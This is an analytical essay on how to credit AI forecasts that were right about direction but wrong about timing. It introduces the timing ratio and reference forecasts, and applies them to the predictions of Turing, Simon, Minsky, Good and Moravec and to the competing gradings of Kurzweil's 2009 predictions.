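# Crediting AI forecasts that were right about direction and wrong about timing

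## What does it mean to be right about direction and wrong about timing?

An artificial intelligence (AI) forecast is a statement about what machines will be able to do at some later time, or about what their use will change. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and companies, governments and online forecasting platforms now produce many of them. Many forecasters name a development that later happens, or now looks likely, but give the wrong date. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell did this in 1958 when they predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. People often call such forecasters right about the direction and wrong about the timing. How much credit they deserve depends on what "direction" covers, how they stated the date, and what the credit is for.

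### Four claims in one forecast

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. A forecaster can be right about some of these and wrong about others. For AI, it helps to sort them into four claims: whether something will happen, when, how far it will go, and by what route. "How far" covers how well the technology performs and how widely people use it. The route is the method used, or the company or country that gets there.

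In an invented case, an analyst named Vera predicts in January 1990 that in January 2000 software will produce the official transcripts of half of all hearings in her country's courts, using pronunciation rules that linguists write by hand. The courts accept their first official machine transcript in January 2010.

| Claim | Vera's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | Courts will take official transcripts from software | They did | Right |
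| When | January 2000 | January 2010 | Ten years too early |
| How far | Half of all hearings | A tenth in 2010, half by January 2015 | Wrong in 2010, right by 2015 |
| Route | Rules that linguists write by hand | Software that learns from recordings | Wrong |

Anyone who says that Vera got the direction right is judging only whether the event happened and excusing her other errors. Real graders also excuse some errors and not others. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions a year later. It gives half credit for the right event at the wrong size, or the right trend through the wrong actor, but none for an event that happens late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, and in 2019 it marked that prediction a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of export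 controls.

There is some evidence that predicting whether something will happen and predicting when take different skills. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that came true, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The conclusion about experts is weaker, since they may have picked events that were likely anyway. The researchers also found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it, so their sample doesn't show a general tendency to expect technology too soon.

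Vera's is a too-early forecast: its date came before the event did, so she expected the event too soon. Suppose that her colleague Tomas, also writing in January 1990, named January 2020. His is a too-late forecast, because its date came after the event. The timing error, the gap between the forecast date and the date of the event, is ten years for both of them. The timing ratio tells them apart. It is the time the event actually took, divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast:

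timing ratio = (date of event − day of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − day of forecast)

Vera's ratio is 20/10, or 2. Tomas's is 20/30, or about 0.67. A ratio above 1 means the forecast date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. The ratio also accounts for how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Someone who in January 1960 had forecast January 2000 would share Vera's ten-year error but have a ratio of only 50/40, or 1.25. At short range, the ratio can make a small error look large. A lawyer who expects a ruling in one month and gets it in three has a ratio of 3 and an error of two months.

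Both measures depend on resolution, which means deciding by a stated criterion whether and when a forecast event happened. Vera gave one date for what turned out to be two events. She was ten years early if the criterion is the first official transcript, and fifteen years early if it is the day software reached half of all hearings, which raises her ratio to 2.5. An error about the extent of a change is often a timing error measured against a higher threshold.

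Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, limit the ordinary measures of accuracy to forecasts that give a numerical probability for an event defined well enough that people can clearly settle whether it occurred. Metaculus, an online platform that scores thousands of forecasters, says in its *FAQ* that readers should be able to agree on a question's outcome both before and after the event. Its example of a question that fails this test is "When will the United States collapse?"

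Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, often leave unclear which event they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, separates three stages: the capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and the effects show up in the economy or in national security. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster than wiring. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study cites, the median forecast was 2047 for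 machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Nobody can measure the timing error of such a forecast without knowing which event the forecaster meant.

### Dates, deadlines and distributions

Vera gave only one date, January 2000, so we can't tell whether she considered 2003 very unlikely or quite likely. Anyone who grades her forecast has to decide how large an error to allow, because she didn't say.

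A deadline removes that guesswork by turning the forecast into a yes-or-no question. Metaculus even fixes the wording: "before 2010" means before midnight at the start of 1 January 2010 in universal time, and the platform prefers "before" to "by" because it is clearer. But a deadline treats very different outcomes alike. If Vera had said "before 2000", she would be exactly as wrong as if the courts had banned the software for good. A deadline also hides errors in the other direction, when something arrives much earlier than expected. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century, and according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. An innovation from 1970 and one from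 1999 both meet that deadline, although the difference would have mattered a good deal to a company planning around the list.

A date distribution is a forecast that spreads probability over possible dates, including "never". Vera might have given the courts a 10% chance of accepting software before 1995, 35% before 2000, 60% before 2010 and 80% before 2030, which leaves 20% for later or never. Each of these dated probabilities is also a deadline forecast. Her median, the date by which she thought the event as likely as not to have happened, falls around 2006 if she spread her probability evenly between 2000 and 2010. Measured from her median, she was about four years early instead of ten.

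In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, the economists Hoga and Lehmann (2026) write such a forecast in general form. Let T be the date of the event, τ the last date the question covers, and F(t) = P(T ≤ t) the probability that the event has happened by time t. The value of F just before τ is the forecaster's probability that the event will happen within the period, and the way F rises to that value shows when the forecaster expects it. The remaining probability combines an event at τ, an event after τ and no event at all, because an observer at τ cannot tell a late event from one that will never happen. Metaculus resolves such cases as beyond the question's range. For example, it resolved a question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster as "later than 29 March 2022", because the company had not launched one by then.

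Quoting one date from a distribution leaves out most of the information in it. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) imagine a factory product that lasts six months on average. The median product lasts 5.67 months, and one in ten fails within 3.15 months. A forecaster who believed these figures could honestly say three months or six, depending on whether the customer had asked about early failures or the average.

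Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. None of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast. When newspapers later reported on how the authors had changed their dates, they replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained "substantial errors".

### Direction compared with what?

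Being right about direction means little unless someone could have expected otherwise. Weather forecasters learned this in 1884, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

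Finley's forecasts still had some value. He forecast a tornado 100 times, and one came 28 times. By Gilbert's method of allowing for luck, random guessing would have got about two of the 100 right. Finley's record looks poor compared with always forecasting "no tornado" and good compared with random guessing. A simple or rival forecast used for comparison is called a reference forecast, and the choice of reference can determine whether a record is judged good or poor.

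So Vera's "whether" deserves a lot of credit if most lawyers in 1990 thought courts would never trust a machine, and very little if they all expected courts to. "AI systems will improve" was a safe forecast in almost any year since the 1950s. A forecast with no date is safer still, because the forecaster can keep waiting for it to come true. Hoga and Lehmann describe a related problem, the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts get outsized attention after an extreme event such as the 2008 financial crisis, so people who always predict calamity look more accurate than skilled forecasters.

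Calling a forecast "too early" also assumes that the event eventually happened. In January 2005 nobody could have known whether Vera was early or just wrong, only that her timing error, if she had one, was at least five years. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning they know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. Tomas is easier to judge, because we know his date was too late as soon as the event happens.

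Forecasters also use "direction" to mean how a whole body of forecasts is moving. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific predicted years as a weak one, and they advise decision makers to treat the years as tentative. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, so forecasters who all moved the same way could still be wrong.

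### Three purposes of credit

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Murphy, the meteorologist who later retold the Finley story, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes, match what happens, or benefit the people who use it. These correspond, though not perfectly, to three purposes of giving credit.

One purpose of crediting a forecast is to decide whom to believe next. This requires a track record that isn't skewed by the order in which events arrive. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. Even this forecaster appears to set probabilities too low if graded before all the deadlines have passed, because events that come early are already in the record while those running late are still missing. On Metaculus, Lehmann found 35 such early arrivals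 among 2,018 resolved questions. Including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. Excluding questions whose deadlines haven't passed fixes the problem, but Lehmann thinks it is better to collect distributions over dates.

Another purpose is to reward honest forecasts. Vera may have privately expected 2010 but written 2000 because a near date gets more attention. An outcome in 2010 would then vindicate a belief she never published. Hoga and Lehmann show that forecasters can have an incentive to overstate the chance of an early date even under scoring formulas that normally make honesty the best policy. In their hypothetical example, a volcanologist forecasts when the next enormous eruption will come. If it comes soon, the forecast is evaluated soon. If it doesn't, the evaluation may be twenty years away, and most people care less about a reward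 that distant. The volcanologist therefore does best by overstating the chance of an early eruption. In data from a real forecasting tournament, Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive.

The remaining purpose is to judge whether a forecast helped the people who acted on it. The National Research Council's committee counts a forecast as successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, whether or not it was accurate. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, gives two examples of how accuracy and usefulness can differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but nearly useless. A computer model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet can still be very valuable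 to the person writing the public forecast. The model narrowly misses the location, much as Vera narrowly misses the timing.

How much credit Vera's forecast deserves depends on the purpose. A reader choosing whom to believe next has reason to prefer her to anyone who said "never", but her timing error was no smaller than Tomas's. A single date reveals too little of what she thought to judge her honesty. Her forecast helped a court that read it in 1990 and declined to sign a thirty-year contract for stenographers, but it did not help a firm that hired fifty linguists to write pronunciation rules. The following sections test whether real AI forecasts can also earn credit for one purpose and none for another.

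## How far off were the forecasts of AI's first decades?

The dates that AI's pioneers forecast before 1990 were nearly always too early, by nine years to more than fifty. The size of the error depends heavily on the exact wording of each forecast, which is often more careful, or vaguer, than the version people now quote.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a "70 per cent. chance" of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 digits.

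Ordinary desktop computers had about that much memory in 2000, but none could play the game. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot had passed after it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. Many researchers rejected that result. A better date is 2025, when interrogators in five-minute, three-way tests picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Measured against 2025, Turing was 25 years too early, with a timing ratio of 75/50, or 1.5. Using 2014 instead would make the ratio 1.28.

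Turing also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Nobody can put a date on that, because whether speakers expect to be contradicted depends on their audience.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon gave the talk containing his and Newell's predictions in 1957, and a journal printed it in early 1958. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts. Counting from the talk, all four predictions fell due in 1967:

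1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

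The chess forecast is the easiest to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. That was forty years after the talk instead of ten, so the forecast was off by thirty years, or a factor of 4. Deep Blue never held the title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

Simon was wrong about how a computer would win at chess. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he wanted to extract the strategies of expert players and teach them to the machine. Deep Blue won by calculating quickly, and one of its programmers said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

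Later chess forecasts were not always better. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) expected a program called Mac Hack to "master the masters" in four or five years. If that meant beating the world champion, it took 27 years. The error of 22 years is smaller than Simon's, but the actual wait was 5.4 times the five-year forecast, a worse ratio than Simon's.

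The theorem prediction is much harder to grade, because three different events could count as fulfilling it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. And in November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is roughly that the work of computing the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any power of the table's size.

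The ratio is 1.9 for the four-colour proof, 3.9 for the Robbins proof and 6.9 for the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Simon's lecture helps a little in choosing between them. He praised the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell, for finding proofs, and said that verifying them would need only a simple algorithm. By that standard the four-colour proof is a poor fit, since Appel and Haken devised the argument and the machine did the checking. McCune's program did find its proof, but few people outside the specialism had heard of the problem, so its importance is doubtful. VP ≠ VNP has a stronger claim to importance. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, ranked it first among the year's results in his field, at least for now. A very strict grader could still reject all three, because people had stated the conjectures and discovering a theorem might include thinking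 of it.

The music prediction has no agreed date of fulfillment. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the results were "aesthetically interesting". He did not say which critics had to be convinced, or how many, so a few favorable reviews in 1967 might have been enough.

The psychology prediction clearly missed its date. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter of the new approach. As late as 1969 the centre was running no computer simulations of thought. In 1965–66 its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, an explanation of the delay that Simon found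 convincing. But comparing the mind to a computer falls well short of writing most theories as programs, so the prediction is still unfulfilled.

### When would machines match people?

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to around 1965, and American Heritage (2001) gives 1985 as the target year. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the target to 1980.

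Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. That doesn't settle the matter, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. But Simon also predicted only mild changes to the workplace by 1980, with people "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it, and that prediction was not far off.

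In 1959 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That range runs from about 1972 to 1989. This is an early example of a forecaster stating his uncertainty, and it means Good expected his timing ratio to fall between 0.67 and 1.5. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.

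In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody has built one yet.

Good was much more accurate about how AI would be built than about when. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working in parallel and high linguistic ability, that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of today's leading systems, apart from the tiny radio transmitters he thought might connect the neurons. He was also too early on hardware: he was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but processors got there around 2000.

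Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was about 1997. Some graders would say that the AI of 2026 fulfils the forecast, which means it took 59 years instead of 30, a ratio of about 2. Others would say that the forecast is still unfulfilled, so the ratio grows each year. By 1982 Minsky was more cautious and called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

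The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic. Minsky denied the quotation in a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach got Turing's first name wrong, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, and imagined it roaming the moon for months when, according to one historian, it could barely manage straight corridors.

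Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky repeating this is from 1981. The range is so wide that it could hardly be wrong, and it would not have helped anyone make a decision.

Muehlhauser notes that the collection he used has only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and that all three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for roughly $5 million in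 2003, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 had passed it by about 2020. The hardware therefore arrived earlier than Moravec expected, but anyone who took 2010 as the date for a machine with human abilities was at least sixteen years too early.

The table counts in whole years. For events that have not yet happened, it gives the smallest possible error and ratio as of 2026.

| Forecast | Date made | Date forecast | Date of event | Timing error | Timing ratio |
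|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computer plays the imitation game well | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 25 years | 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell: theorem (four-colour) | 1957 | 1967 | 1976 | 9 years | 1.9 |
| Simon and Newell: theorem (Robbins) | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 | 29 years | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: theorem (VP ≠ VNP) | 1957 | 1967 | 2026 | 59 years | 6.9 |
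| Simon and Newell: music | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Simon and Newell: psychology | 1957 | 1967 | Open | 59 years or more | 6.9 or more |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Open | 46 years or more | 3.3 or more |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | 2000 | Open | 26 years or more | 1.7 or more |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved | 1967 | About 1997 | Open or 2026 | 29 years or more | 2.0 or more |
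| Attributed to Minsky: average human intelligence | 1970 | 1978 at the latest | Open | 48 years or more | 7.0 or more |
| Moravec: brain-scale computing for $10 million | 1988 | 2010 | 2003 | 7 years (too late) | 0.7 |

Turing's error and Simon's chess error differ by only five years, but their ratios are very different because Turing allowed fifty years and Simon ten. Moravec's forecast is the only one in the table that gave too late a date, and the only one that extended a measured trend. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that quantitative methods are best at predicting timing, though one case is little evidence. The open forecasts in the table may stay open for a while. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence.

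### Simon's email and Dreyfus's objections

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He wrote that in the same situation he would make all four again on the same grounds, and joked that some people never learn.

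By then Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov and McCune's program had proved the Robbins conjecture, so Simon could point to two of the four forecasts, each about thirty years late. He didn't say whether he was counting those two or why the ten-year limit didn't matter, so it's unclear whether he meant this as a defence or a joke.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the forecasts were wrong about more than dates. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that people solve problems in ways the programs of the time could not copy. People notice things at the edge of their attention, cope with ambiguity, and home in on a promising part of a problem without checking every alternative. In his view, success on simple tasks was therefore no evidence that researchers were approaching general intelligence.

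Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing, but after reading it he judged that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers barely replied, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. Darrach's article, despite its faults, contains an example of the difficulty. In 1970 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

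Dreyfus's own claims about machines have a mixed record. He argued that a chess program could not get far by searching through possible moves, because their number grows too fast, but he was wrong about that method. Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching around 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus's statements about what a "digital computer" could never do are also wrong if taken literally, since language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant computers programmed with the methods of the day. On that reading, much of what he wrote about language and pattern recognition still holds. But a claim that something is impossible has no forecast date, so it has no timing ratio, and it can hold up for decades before failing completely.

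Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain with networks of artificial neurons had a long-range future, but that he did not expect much "in the way of spectacular results within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right on both points. He also thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off.

### How common was the optimism?

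Muehlhauser investigated for Open Philanthropy whether AI's history of excessive hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and concluded that some, but not all, of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no estimate of how fast the field would move, and he suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

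After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. These had commercial uses, and one saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" during that boom, at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned the field not to promise too much again.

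In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty, which means after 2022. The last group was right, whether human-level AI has arrived since then or still lies ahead. So the middle of the field in 1972 was far more cautious than its famous names. However, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the survey seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so its median of fifty is a rough figure.

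### A database of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

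Gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common. Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions the paper labelled expert and 13 of the 33 it labelled non-expert. The paper also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which it could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

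The paper's best-known conclusion was that experts did no better than anyone else, because their predictions looked the same as non-experts' predictions and as 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. Both comparisons have serious problems.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's public data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Good, Moravec and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers. Half of the predictions by people outside AI and futurism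 were more than 75 years ahead, though the groups are small.

The comparison with failed predictions has the censoring problem described in the previous section. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 a third of forecasters say ten years, a third say twenty and a third say thirty. By 2011 all three batches of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year batches and one of the thirty-year batches. Half of the failures are then ten-year forecasts, although these were only a third of the forecasts made each year. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the full set, so a close match between the two doesn't show that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

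The sample also came mostly from a few sources. In a cleaned set of 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The research group AI Impacts had cleaned the set by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

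Forecasts made before and after 2000, by contrast, put human-level AI about the same number of years away. This can be rational, though it looks bad. Someone who thinks there is a steady 3.4% chance of success each year will always give a median of twenty years, however many years have passed without it.

AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The second reason applies to the forecasts in the table above, which were included because people kept quoting them.

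## How much does a record depend on who grades the near misses?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of early machines for reading text and recognising speech, left a more complete record than the pioneers whose forecasts people still quote. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made more than a hundred claims about life in 2009, on subjects including computers, schools, medicine and war. Kurzweil later put his success rate at 86%, while two groups of volunteers put it at 42% and 30%. Surprisingly little of that gap comes from events that happened late.

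### Kurzweil's own count

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct by the end of that year, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He got his 86% accuracy figure by adding the 12 to the 115.

He graded a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next few years. The 12 predictions he counted as successes this way in 2010 were therefore new forecasts of events that had not happened yet.

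Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In 2010 the fastest computer in the world ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one that would reach the target in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil defended it as off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, because speeds rise so quickly that a machine can be eight times too slow and still only about three years late. The target took about 13 years to reach instead of 10, a timing ratio of 1.3.

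Kurzweil's score also depends on how he divided up the book. In January 2010 he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book, according to the science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He rated 89 of them entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong, which gave him a score of 94%.

### What the outside graders did

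Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 study of dated AI predictions, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a discussion forum, and on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, and another graded only ten. Together they gave 531 grades, or about three per statement.

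Some of the instructions helped Kurzweil. Graders were to count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. They were also not to mark a prediction down for being trivial. But the instructions were strict about clarity. Graders were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and a prediction had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

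Of the volunteers' grades, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Weighting each volunteer equally, instead of each grade, made very little difference. Armstrong concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

A second group worked on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. They had the same two-year allowance but chose which statements to grade, and could add second opinions on ones already graded. They produced 171 first grades and 33 second opinions, of which 30% were true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Because most statements had only one grade, a few harsh volunteers could have changed the total substantially. Their instructions also left out the rule to judge each statement separately, so one false sentence may have counted against the sentences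 around it.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Grades came back from 34 people, most of whom graded every statement. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) gave forecasts no extra years to come true. In their example, a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, but the same forecast for "around 2018" could count as true or weakly true. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports grades of 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The lower score could reflect the longer horizon, the stricter rule on dates, or both.

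The graders of the 2019 predictions agreed only moderately. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would be complete agreement and 2 an even split between true and false. The only statements they graded unanimously were five predictions about lifelike virtual communication or touch, which they all marked false.

Dan Luu, a programmer, published a much harsher audit in 2022. He worked alone from Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions for dates between 1985 and 2019. A business associate of Kurzweil's had cited that list in support of the 86% figure. Luu read each prediction literally and gave no credit for near misses. He found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%, and said that counting three doubtful ones as correct would make it 7 of 62.

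| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Treatment of late events | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Himself | Credit if expected within a few years | 86% | 2% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, main group | 172 for 2009 | 9 | Two extra years | 42% | 46% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, Youtopia group | 171 for 2009 | Volunteers who chose their own statements | Two extra years | 30% | 57% |
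| Armstrong's repeat | 105 for 2019 | 34 | No extra time | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | Himself | No extra time | 7% | 93% |

Only the gradings for 2009 cover the same material, so the 7% doesn't show that Luu was six times as strict as Armstrong's volunteers.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Lateness can account for only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Counting 12 late predictions as correct raised his score from 78% to 86%. The volunteers also made an allowance for lateness, and their score was 42%, 36 points below Kurzweil's score without the late predictions.

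Vague wording explains more of the disagreement between graders. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" by 2009. When a blogger questioned this in January 2010, Kurzweil answered that many, if not most, of the semiconductors being made at the time were three-dimensional. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that even in 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. In his longer report, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to most of the chips in two categories, image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices. He and Rennie could accept the same sales figures and still disagree, because the prediction didn't specify how widely used the chips had to be.

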